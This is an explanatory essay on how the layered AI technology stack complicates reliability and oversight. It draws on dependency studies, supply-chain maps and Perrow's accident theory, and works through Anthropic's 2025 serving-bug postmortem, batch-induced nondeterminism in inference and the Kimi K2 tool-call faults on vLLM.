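# The complexity of the AI technology stack and its effects on reliability and oversight

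## What the AI stack contains and why it is hard to manage

An AI stack is the set of layers behind an AI product. It runs from the chips and the compilers that prepare a model to run on them, through the model and the hosted services that sell access to it, to the application people use. Several companies usually build and run these layers. Each company has a description of what the neighbouring layers accept and return, but can rarely see inside them. Layered software is much older than AI, and programmers have good tools for managing it, but those tools work poorly on the trained model because nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its contents.

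### One question, from the screen to the chip and back

Suppose a clothing retailer runs a support chatbot, and a customer asks whether it is too late to return a coat bought on 3 November. The application is the web page or phone app that takes the question. It identifies the customer and passes the question to the harness, the software that supplies a model with prompts, memory and tools and acts on the model's output. The harness puts a system prompt before the question, which contains the retailer's standing instructions about tone, forbidden topics and when to bring in a person. It also adds the earlier messages in the conversation and a list of available tools.

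Return policies differ from shop to shop, so the harness next searches the retailer's policy documents. Some weeks earlier, the retailer's engineers split these documents into passages and ran each one through an embedding model, a small model that turns text into a long list of numbers and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. They stored the lists in an index. Now the same model converts the customer's question into numbers, the index returns the passages whose numbers are closest, and the harness adds those passages to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The answer therefore depends on two trained models, the embedding model and the one that writes the reply.

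The retailer rents its main model from a model company. Model companies use different request formats, so many developers use a connecting library, a package that accepts one common format and translates it for the company receiving the request. LiteLLM, which attackers compromised in March 2026, is one such library. The translated request then goes over the internet to the model company's API, an interface that lets one program call another.

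The serving software sits behind the API and runs the trained model to answer requests. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) divides this part of the stack into a router, a runtime and the hardware. The router chooses among many running copies of the model, so two customers who ask the same question can easily be served by different machines. In the design that *Lodestar* (2026) describes, the router splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and works out how much of the prompt's opening each copy has already processed and still holds in memory. It then applies its routing rule to those figures and sends the request to the copy that ranks best.

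The runtime then takes over on the chosen machine. *Flama* (2026) explains that, in its own serving framework, the software has to prepare the messages before the model receives them. It fits them into a chat template, which marks where the system prompt stops and the customer's words start, and then converts the result into token numbers. The request waits in a queue until there is enough free memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the next steps. The runtime processes the whole prompt in one pass and caches the intermediate results. It then produces one token per step, working on many customers' requests in the same batch. If memory runs short, it suspends the lowest-priority requests and resumes them later. It stops generating an answer when the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its maximum length.

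A chip performs a model's arithmetic by running small programs, called kernels, that suit its design. A compiler can generate these in advance, or the runtime can pick them from a library. Many hosts (companies that run a model and sell access to it) also quantize the model, which means storing its parameters at reduced precision to save memory. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that the choice of kernel and the loss of precision can both change the numbers the model produces, while its name stays the same.

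The model's first output in this case is a tool call, a structured request to look up the customer's order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the purchase date to the conversation and sends everything down the stack again. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* describes a tradeoff for the model company while the lookup runs. Keeping the cached results from the first pass saves work on the second but ties up scarce chip memory. On the second pass the model produces an answer, and an output filter checks it against the retailer's rules. The filter may pass the answer, block it, rewrite it or make the model try again. The customer can therefore receive something quite different from what the model would produce if tested on its own.

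If the answer were wrong, the retailer would naturally consult the trace, which is the record of the steps, messages and tool calls in one run. The retailer's trace covers the application, the harness, the search and the filter, but it stops at the API. The record of what happened between sending the request and receiving the text is in the model company's logs, and perhaps also in a third company's if the model company rents its chips.

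### How much software is involved

In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm tried to measure the size of the AI stack. They listed the jobs that an AI system needs software for, such as organising training runs or storing document indexes, and used a language model to help collect candidate open-source projects for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an engineering blog or a systems paper, documented its use in production. They then checked that every job had at least one project and fixed each of the 48 remaining projects at a released version.

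A dependency is software that another piece of software needs, and a transitive dependency is one needed by another dependency. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. When Cesarano and Monperrus used the standard package managers to find the transitive dependencies as well, the total came to 11,508 packages. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. The packages they depend on add another 309 million, nearly four for each line the operator chose, which brings the total to about 392 million. Shared tools for containers, deployment and monitoring make up 51 million of the 82.6 million lines, so most of the projects' own code is general infrastructure.

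The figure of 392 million is too low because it leaves out several kinds of code. For components in C and C++, the researchers recorded only direct dependencies. They left out links to the Linux kernel and to the drivers that operate the chips, because package managers do not record those links, and they skipped generated code and code copied from elsewhere. The sample is open source, so it also excludes the model companies' closed software. For the retailer, however, the figure is too high, because the retailer rents a model and will never install the training software. The figure also includes all the code present, whether or not any request ever runs it. It is best read as a rough measure of how much code somebody has to trust for a system like this to exist.

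Other software also has long dependency lists. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) puts the transitive dependencies of a single production service at hundreds or even thousands. Size alone would make AI stacks only a larger version of a familiar problem.

### Four gaps in the tools

The tools that manage ordinary software work on what the KTH paper calls symbolic artifacts, such as source code, prompt templates and settings, which people can read, compare and rebuild. Training produces a model's parameters, and reading them reveals very little about what the model will do. Cesarano and Monperrus describe four properties that an AI stack loses as a result.

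Verifiability means that an outsider can establish that a file is what its producer says it is. For ordinary software, an outsider can compile the published source again and check whether the result is identical, bit for bit. This check doesn't work for trained models, even when everyone is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total, and on parallel chips that order varies from run to run. The small differences compound over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure produce different models. If an attacker broke into a training cluster and planted a hidden behaviour in the model, the model would still have valid signatures. A customer who repeated the training would get a different file, but this wouldn't reveal the tampering, because the files would have differed without it.

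Versioning is the ability to lock a working set of components and return to it, and the retailer's document search shows how it can fail. An engineer installs a better embedding model and forgets to rebuild the index. The search now compares numbers the new model produced for the question with numbers the old model produced for the passages. These comparisons mean little, so the search returns the wrong passages. Package managers don't detect the mismatch because no file records which model the index goes with. Prompts have a similar unrecorded dependency on the model they were tuned on. When an application uses a model through an API, the model's owner can change it from outside the application, as users of GPT-4 found in 2023.

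Observability is the ability to notice that behaviour has changed and to find out which component changed it. In the paper's example, a chatbot with document search starts giving worse answers. Within two weeks, engineers had rebuilt the index with a new embedding model, tightened the output filter and edited the system prompt. The dashboards show normal speed and error rates. This is a silent failure, a fault that worsens results without producing an error message, and the team may learn of it only when complaints pile up. By then, any of the three changes could be the cause, and the team has no record of which versions produced which answer.

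In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image-text pairs that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the data where feasible. Nobody could list those models, because no software traced the dataset to the models trained on it, or those models to the modified copies that other people had made.

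Cesarano and Monperrus mostly propose extending existing practice. Programmers already use a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package so that anyone can rebuild the same system, and they propose one that also covers models, prompts, indexes and filters. They also propose labeling every response with the versions that produced it. A competent team seems able to do both for the parts it runs itself. These remedies fall short when the model is rented through an API, because a retailer can record which version it wants but cannot keep a copy, and has to trust the owner to keep serving it.

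It is harder to say how serious the gaps are in practice. The paper measures the stack's size, but it argues for the gaps from scenarios and a handful of incidents, and it has no figures on how often any of them has caused a failure. It also slightly overstates the contrast with ordinary software, which it describes as failing loudly. Many conventional programs produce wrong results for years without an error message.

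### The organisations behind the layers

Software dependencies do not show the contracts between organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) maps the companies, public bodies and other organisations that supply one another with models, chips, data and money. The researchers began with 36 large model providers and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, investments and similar deals in each month since November 2022. A language model then extracted from the results every pair of organisations with a stated relationship and labelled the type of relationship. The map draws on over 13,000 documents and contains about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers dropped names that appeared fewer than three times.

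The entries show that a customer may have no direct relationship with the company whose model produces the answer. In one entry, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, so a retailer that bought its chatbot from IBM could depend on OpenAI without having signed a contract with it. The map also looks very concentrated. Among companies, the best-connected tenth account for about 80% of the recorded relationships, and the part covering chips and computing power is the most concentrated of those measured.

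These figures need some care. The search started from big model providers and reached everyone else through them, so those providers were bound to appear near the centre. The sources are public, mostly in English and returned by a search engine set to San Francisco. When the relationships are grouped by month, about 80% rest on a single document. Cen and colleagues checked 50 entries by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. Of the other five, four had sources that could no longer be checked and one had the wrong status. The check suggests that the recorded entries are mostly accurate, but it doesn't measure how much is missing. Coverage is probably thinnest at the retailer's end, where small firms buy services without a press release. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits, and also note that spreading the work over so many organisations fragments responsibility when something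 goes wrong.

### Entanglement, complexity and coupling

A stack with many parts is not hard to manage if each part can be changed and repaired separately. Two older bodies of work explain why this may not be possible.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes what Google engineers learned from maintaining prediction systems. During training, a model with inputs x₁ to xₙ is fitted so that the weight on each input depends on all the others. If the typical values of x₁ change, the best weights for the other inputs change too. Adding or removing an input has the same effect. The paper calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", a principle it extends to training settings, data selection and almost any other adjustment.

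Correcting an error in one part of the stack can therefore make another part perform worse. For example, a model may have learned to allow for an input from another team's system that always reads slightly too high. If that team corrects the error without telling anyone, the model's predictions will suddenly get worse. Sculley and colleagues add that other programs often start using a model's output without the model owners' knowledge, so the owners cannot warn the people whom a change will affect.

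The slogan is too strong for a chatbot as a whole. Editing the output filter does not change the model's parameters, and most components in the retailer's stack were never trained together. But engineers still fit one part to another's quirks. If an engineer spends a month adjusting a prompt until the model stops adding apologies, the prompt depends on that model's faults, and switching to a better model may well break it.

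The sociologist Charles Perrow came to the subject through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures, three of which had happened before. Operators could have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

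Perrow drew two ideas from this. A system has interactive complexity when failures in separate parts can combine in ways its designers did not expect and its operators cannot understand at the time. It has tight coupling when it has no slack, so a failure spreads to the next part before anyone can step in. The two are independent. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so if it breaks, everyone can see what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can fill in for an absent lecturer and the dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow held that a serious accident in such a system is inevitable, even if rare, and called it a normal accident.

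An AI stack fits much of Perrow's description of complexity in *Normal Accidents*. Operators get indirect information, because their dashboards show speed and errors but not whether the answers are good. Single components also serve many others. For example, when Nvidia updates a base image that many companies build on, the training jobs and live services that inherit from it change together. Safeguards add more parts, and Perrow argued that extra warnings and safety devices can create new kinds of accident. An output filter that blocks good answers is a mild example.

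Coupling varies much more. The retailer's customer can phone the shop or ask again tomorrow. An agent (a model in a harness that takes a series of actions towards a goal) has far less slack if it issues refunds with nobody checking between steps.

In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for accidents that happen even though everyone has tried hard to play safe. He does not apply it to Chernobyl, Bhopal or Fukushima, which he blames on management. The same standard is useful for AI failures. A fault in a complicated stack was not necessarily caused by the complexity, because ordinary testing might have found it.

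### What layers are good for

Layers are useful partly because they hide detail. The retailer can run a chatbot without employing anyone who understands chip memory, and the model company can replace its chips without asking the retailer to rewrite anything. Cen and colleagues attribute the whole network of suppliers to the efficiency gained from specialisation. A firm that only serves models will probably do it better than a clothing retailer would. Despite their warnings, Sculley and colleagues start from the view that strong boundaries between components make software easier to maintain.

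Good boundaries can also make a system safer. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but think he is too pessimistic, because the only safety measure he considers is redundancy, which means adding spare parts and backups. Engineers can also simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Their example is air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. In 2012, Perrow himself recommended building systems from modules so that a failure in one stays there and engineers can test each separately.

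This reply seems right for most of the AI stack, but it depends on each boundary specifying everything the layer above relies on. A database meets that condition fairly well, because the same query on the same data should return the same rows whatever disk is underneath. The retailer relies on how a model behaves, including its tone, its caution and how it lays out a list, and an API's documentation can specify only a little of that. The reason, according to Sculley and colleagues, is that people turn to machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot write the desired behaviour as ordinary program logic.

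### Two sums

If an answer depends on twenty components that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the chance that all twenty work is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. At 10,000 questions a day, roughly 200 would run into a fault.

That is probably too optimistic. A figure like 99.9% normally counts requests that came back without an error, so a search that returns the wrong passage counts as a success. If each component also silently gave a bad result in one of every hundred remaining cases, the chance of a sound answer would fall to about 80%. Components can also work exactly as designed and still fail in combination, as the new embedding model and the old index do. Dulac and colleagues use this point to argue against counting failures at all.

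If the twenty components tended to fail at the same time, the share of time with everything working would rise towards 99.9%, but backups would be less effective. Two hosts that each fail 0.1% of the time would both be down only a millionth of the time if they failed independently, but this could rise to as much as a thousandth if both depend on the same cloud region or the same faulty library. Failures can also cause one another. When a slow search service makes the harness repeat its requests, the repeats may overload the model servers, whose 99.9% availability was measured under lighter load.

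Testing every combination of component versions can take a long time. If a system has five components, such as the model, system prompt, embedding model, runtime and output filter, and four versions of each are in circulation, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Running a one-hour evaluation (a repeatable test of what the system does) on each in turn would take about six weeks without a break. A sixth component with four versions would increase that to nearly six months.

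A sensible team would test a selection of the combinations rather than all of them. Sixteen well-chosen combinations are enough to pair every version of each component with every version of each other component at least once, which should catch faults that involve only two components. They can miss a fault that involves three, like the one that made the chatbot worse after changes to its index, filter and prompt. The retailer also has to know which combination it is running. It sets the version of its own prompt, embedding model and filter, but the model company sets the runtime, can change it at any time, and has no particular reason to tell the retailer.

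## Three overlapping faults in the servers behind Claude, August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had become worse. The trouble came from three separate faults in the serving software that overlapped for about a week, not from any change to the models. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published on 17 September, gives far more technical detail than the company usually does and covers the part of the stack that customers cannot see in their own traces.

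### Three kinds of chip and three sales channels

Customers could buy access to Claude through Anthropic's own API or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models ran on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Using all three gave Anthropic more capacity in more parts of the world, but each kind needs its own optimisations. Anthropic required answers to be of the same quality whichever chip produced them, so it needed to check any change to the serving software on every platform and configuration.

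| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error starts sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers |
| 25 August | A misconfiguration on TPU servers starts corrupting output |
| 26 August | New token-selection code exposes a compiler fault |
| 29 August | A load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
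| 2 September | Anthropic withdraws the misconfiguration |
| 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and withdraws the new token-selection code from Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic withdraws that code from Claude Opus 3 |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes the postmortem, with the routing fix still on its way to Bedrock |

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens and had configured separate servers for it. The routing error sent some ordinary short requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic did not explain why servers configured for long prompts would do badly on short ones. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of requests that were misrouted, which in the worst hour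 reached twenty times its initial level.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This share is much higher than 0.8% because agents send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a person who sent 45 of them would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request. At a 16% rate, a person who sent only two would have about the same chance.

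Anthropic's routing was "sticky", which means that once a server had answered a user, it was likely to receive that user's next requests as well. The requests were therefore not independent. One programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague with the same model and settings saw nothing wrong, and their reports would have contradicted each other even though both were accurate.

The share of misrouted requests also differed between the cloud platforms that sell access to Claude, which added to the confusion. It peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock but stayed below four requests in a million on Vertex AI, so a developer who tried to reproduce a complaint on Vertex AI would almost certainly have failed.

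### Corrupted output

The misconfiguration of 25 August affected the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked a question in English may have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It did not affect customers of Bedrock or Vertex AI.

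Anthropic noticed part of the problem quickly. Simon Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early company notice reporting that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for two and a half days after an update to the serving software. Anthropic had by then withdrawn the update from that model. The dates match those in the postmortem, so this was presumably the same misconfiguration. If so, it stayed in place for Sonnet 4 for another five days after Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1.

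### How the software picks a token

The compiler fault was in the code that chooses each token. A language model produces a score ℓ for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. At any other temperature, the software draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

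Suppose the retailer's chatbot has written "You can return the coat within 30", and the model gives "days" a probability of 0.90, "calendar" 0.06 and "business" 0.03. The remaining 0.01 is spread across thousands of tokens that make no sense here. If each token in a 200-token answer had a 1% chance of being nonsense, about 87% of answers would contain at least one nonsensical token.

The software therefore removes unlikely tokens before it draws one at random. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, so k = 2 would leave "days" and "calendar". Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, so a threshold of 0.99 would leave all three words. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a common sequence in which the software applies top-k, then top-p, and then makes the random draw. Anthropic typically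 set its top-p threshold to 0.99 or 0.999.

### Two precisions

Top-p sampling ranks the most likely tokens by probability. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so tens of chips or more had to coordinate the sorting. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, the only setting at which the model must always choose that token.

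The cause was a mismatch in numerical precision. The models computed their probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the numbers it can represent are 1/512 apart, so probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4010 both round to 205/512, or about 0.4004. In a 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers in this range are about 0.00000003 apart, so the two probabilities stay distinct.

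The part of a TPU that does this work runs natively in 32 bits. Its compiler, XLA, can therefore save time by converting some 16-bit operations to 32 bits, and the setting that allows this is on by default. One step, working in 16 bits, could treat the two tokens as tied and take whichever came first, while another, working in 32 bits, ranked the second token higher.

A simplified example shows how the software can discard the most likely token. Suppose one step finds that the highest probability is 0.4000, rounds it to 0.4004 and passes that number on as a cut-off. The next step works in 32 bits and keeps only tokens whose probability reaches the cut-off. The most likely token has a probability of 0.4000, so the software discards it, even though the compiler has worked as designed.

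### A workaround that hid another fault

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers wrote a workaround for the temperature-zero case. By August 2025 they had traced the problem to the compiler setting, and the new code of 26 August corrected the mismatch in precision. They removed the workaround at the same time because they believed they had fixed the cause of the problem.

The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a different operation, approximate top-k, which the TPU software used to find the most likely tokens quickly. This operation may make mistakes about the least likely ones, which should hardly affect quality. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, a compiler bug made it return completely wrong results that could leave out the most likely token. Without the workaround, those results reached users.

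Many of these errors would have been hard to spot. If the chatbot loses "days" from its three options, it will write "calendar" two times out of three, and "30 calendar days" is a good answer. In a computer program, the only valid next token may be a closing bracket, and losing it produces a syntax error, which looks much like the output corruption that began a day earlier. Even Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, later attributed the Thai characters to the missing tokens, although the postmortem attributes them to the misconfiguration.

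Sculley and colleagues had warned in 2015 that correcting one component can make another perform worse. They were writing about trained models, but here it happened in ordinary code. The bug was also very hard to reproduce, because its behavior changed with the operations that ran before and after it and with whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the new code there too as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k, which turned out to slow the system much less than it once had, and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision.

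InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* collects reactions from other engineers. Mike Hearn pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which are automatic checks on single pieces of code. A test that compared the approximate top-k with an exact one at many batch sizes might well have found the bug, but it might also have missed it, because the bug appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations.

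Philipp Schmid, of Google DeepMind, wondered whether using three kinds of chip was worth the slower development and the harm to customers. The evidence for this concern is mixed. The routing error came from how Anthropic divided requests between servers, and it appeared in all three sales channels. The other two faults arose on TPUs, so a company that used only TPUs could also have had them. But having three platforms made the reports harder to interpret and required more checking.

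### Why diagnosis took so long

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also tested changes by hand and deployed them first to small "canary" groups. These checks missed all three faults. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still complete a task after producing a bad token.

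Statistical noise was another reason. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of an evaluation's questions right. With 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server and all of them fail, the score drops by only 0.64 points. The evaluation would need roughly 31,000 questions before the fault began and the same number after it for that drop to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

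A larger evaluation might not have caught these faults. If engineers send test questions straight to a correctly configured server, they bypass the router and cannot detect a routing error. The compiler bug depended on batch size, which may differ between a small canary group and full traffic. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not at first connect them with the load-balancing change.

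Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation by restricting when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore had many complaints but few of the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. Complaints are also unreliable evidence. Willison remarks that people are often wrong when they say a model has got worse.

On 9 September, in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported two faults that it had already resolved, while it continued to investigate complaints about Opus 4.1. In the postmortem eight days later, the company said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and that it planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems. It added tests for unexpected characters to its release process, promised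 tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting bad answers. These changes suit the faults fairly well, especially the tests on live systems, which include the router. They did not prevent a similar problem in spring 2026, when changes to Claude Code again caused a decline that was hard to tell from normal variation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

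### Identical requests, different answers

Normal variation in a model's answers is larger than most users would expect. At temperature zero there is no random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in September 2025 with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time, produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

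Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel chips add numbers. That order can vary in training, but it almost never does in the operations that generate text. The researchers repeated a single matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU and got an identical result every time.

They traced the variation to the number of requests in each batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, use the sum a + b + c + d to explain why batch size matters. When the batch is large, each core of the chip gets a whole sum and adds from left to right. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits the sum between cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d).

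Suppose the numbers are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the computer keeps three significant digits. Adding from left to right gives 100 at every step, because 100.4 rounds back to 100. Adding in pairs gives 100 and 0.8, and their sum, 100.8, rounds to 101. Real formats keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result, which can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

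After one token changes, the rest of the answer usually changes too, because the model builds on what it has already produced. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but agreed very little after the first difference.

Besides batching, reusing cached results can also change a model's output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports a test in which a small model worked through 80 multi-step tasks, with requests sent one at a time so that batch size could not vary. The test compared runs that reused cached results from earlier prompts with runs that recomputed them. The runs took different courses on 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit parameters and on 82.5% with 4-bit parameters.

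### The price of repeatable answers

To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests are in the batch. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

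Other developers soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, is about 34% slower on average, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Customers share batches, so one request that needs a repeatable answer can slow the others. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second, but only 415 if one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer. They proposed generating text as usual, rechecking it in batches of fixed size and redoing any part that differs. Zhao and colleagues instead pad the batches with dummy entries so that their size never changes during generation.

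By November 2026, making results repeatable added little processing time in at least some setups. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast kernels already give repeatable results, and that results vary because the software switches between kernels according to the batch. They fixed the choice of kernels in advance, which took only 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in repeatable modes of SGLang and another serving program, vLLM. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into both training and serving, and describes the overhead as "minimal" in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

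The built-in modes do not always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested them on two models while varying the batches, how the software split up prompts and whether it used cached results. Most configurations passed every test on Llama 3.1 8B, but all of them failed some tests of every type on Gemma 3 4B. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta, and its list of validated models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee holds only while the hardware and software stay the same, so their method would not make Claude's answers match across Trainium, GPUs and TPUs.

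### Telling variation from a fault

Ordinary variation changes individual answers without making them worse overall. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server, the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems changed. In the caching study, some maths answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in accuracy. A fault like Anthropic's makes answers worse more often than it makes them better. Either could produce a single bad answer, so engineers need many answers to tell them apart.

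Qin and colleagues point out that a repeatable system can still give the same wrong answer every time. Repeatability would still probably have helped Anthropic's engineers, because the compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes. If the software had done the same calculation at every batch size, the bug would have appeared consistently or not at all.

Karvonen and colleagues found a way to look for faults without removing the variation. The server and a checker use the same random numbers to pick each token. The checker runs the server's answer through a trusted copy of the model to find the token it would have picked at each position. Where the tokens differ, it measures how far the server's token scored below its own. Harmless rounding produces few differences, mostly between tokens that were nearly tied, and over 98% of tokens match exactly. A fault produces more differences or larger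 ones.

In one test, the researchers simulated a bug that made the software pick 1% of tokens at random from the two or 32 most likely, regardless of their scores. The method detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On a larger Qwen model, its standard measure missed the milder version when the researchers counted results from several types of GPU as normal. The measure worked again when the server and the checker used the same hardware and software, or when the researchers gave more weight to rare, large differences. A company with three kinds of chip would therefore do better to check each against its own reference than to set one tolerance for all three.

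The method requires a copy of the model. Anthropic could use it to check its own servers, and customers of an open-weight model could use it to compare hosts, but a retailer that rents access to Claude has no copy and so could not use it.

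## One open-weight model, many hosts: Kimi K2 and gpt-oss

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so any company can run the model and sell access to it. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, each have a dozen or more hosts. These hosts can all download the same parameters, but their customers may get quite different results because each host chooses or writes the software that turns a conversation into model input and the model's output into an answer.

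Listed prices are a poor guide to how hosts differ. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) examined hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. For many models, hosts' listed prices were close to the developer's, while speed, context length and error handling varied more. The researchers work for a company that routes requests between hosts, and they did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good.

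### Three faults between Kimi K2 and vLLM

Moonshot tests hosts of Kimi K2 with a set of 4,000 requests, many of which should lead to a tool call. On Moonshot's own API, the model made 1,286 tool calls, and every one followed its schema, the description of the fields that a call must contain. When an engineer ran the model on the serving program vLLM, it made only 248 calls, and 30 of those were malformed, leaving 218 usable calls, about a sixth as many as on Moonshot's API. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the engineer's account of the debugging, traces the gap to three faults.

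The most damaging problem involved the chat template. Kimi K2's template ends the prompt with a marker that opens the model's turn, but only if the serving software turns on an optional setting. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template function only the settings that the function lists by name. Moonshot's function accepted this setting through a catch-all for extra options instead of listing it, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt then ended right after the user's message, and the model often continued the conversation in plain text when it should have called a tool.

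The engineer found this by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the result to a lower-level interface that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem had to be in how vLLM used the template. Moonshot changed its published files to list the setting by name. The engineer proposed a change to vLLM that would let standard template settings pass through a catch-all.

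A second fault affected conversations that contained earlier tool calls with no accompanying text. vLLM uses lists as its internal format, so it converts an empty message into a list holding one empty piece of text. Kimi K2's template could handle only plain text, so it printed the list into the prompt, including the brackets. Moonshot rewrote the template to accept both forms.

The third fault was in the parser, the code that reads tool calls out of the model's text. Every call has an identifier, which in Kimi K2's format looks like "functions.search:2". The model sometimes wrote "search:2" instead, imitating short identifiers from earlier in the conversation. vLLM's parser looked for the tool's name after the full stop, and when there was no full stop, it discarded the whole call. According to *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot AI's own API had generated short identifiers like these. That API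 renames them before the model receives the conversation, so the problem never appeared there. Moonshot now advises hosts to rename them too.

After the fixes, the model made 1,325 tool calls on vLLM, and 1,007 were valid. (The text of the engineer's account gives 971, but its table and Moonshot's both give 1,007.) In some of the 318 failures, the model called a tool that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model at each step to tokens that fit an available tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The official API's perfect score therefore reflected both the model and the Enforcer, which was not included when people downloaded Kimi K2.

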